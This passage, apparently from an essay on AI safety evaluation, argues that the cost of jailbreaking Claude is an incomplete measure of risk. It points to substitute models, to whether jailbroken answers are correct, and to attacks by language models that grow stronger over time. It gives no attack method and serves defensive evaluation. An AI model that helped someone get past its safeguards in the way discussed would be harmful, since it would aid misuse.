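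The cost of breaking one product also doesn't measure how hard it is to get the same help elsewhere. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack and finds Claude too expensive to break can try Grok or download a model with public weights. Anthropic could raise the cost of breaking Claude from $14,000 to $140,000 without making that person's project any harder. The increase would matter mainly for help that the cheaper models cannot give.

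The cost also doesn't show how much harm a jailbreak allows. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. In one study that Gleave discusses, jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while newer work finds almost no loss in recent leading models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a framework that would rate how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

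Finally, attacks can become easier even if the developer changes nothing. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) studies attacks carried out by language models and uses the results to reason about how long an application will stay safe as those models improve. An attacker in December can use better models than any that existed in July, so the developer has to repeat the test with the newer models before relying on the July figure.
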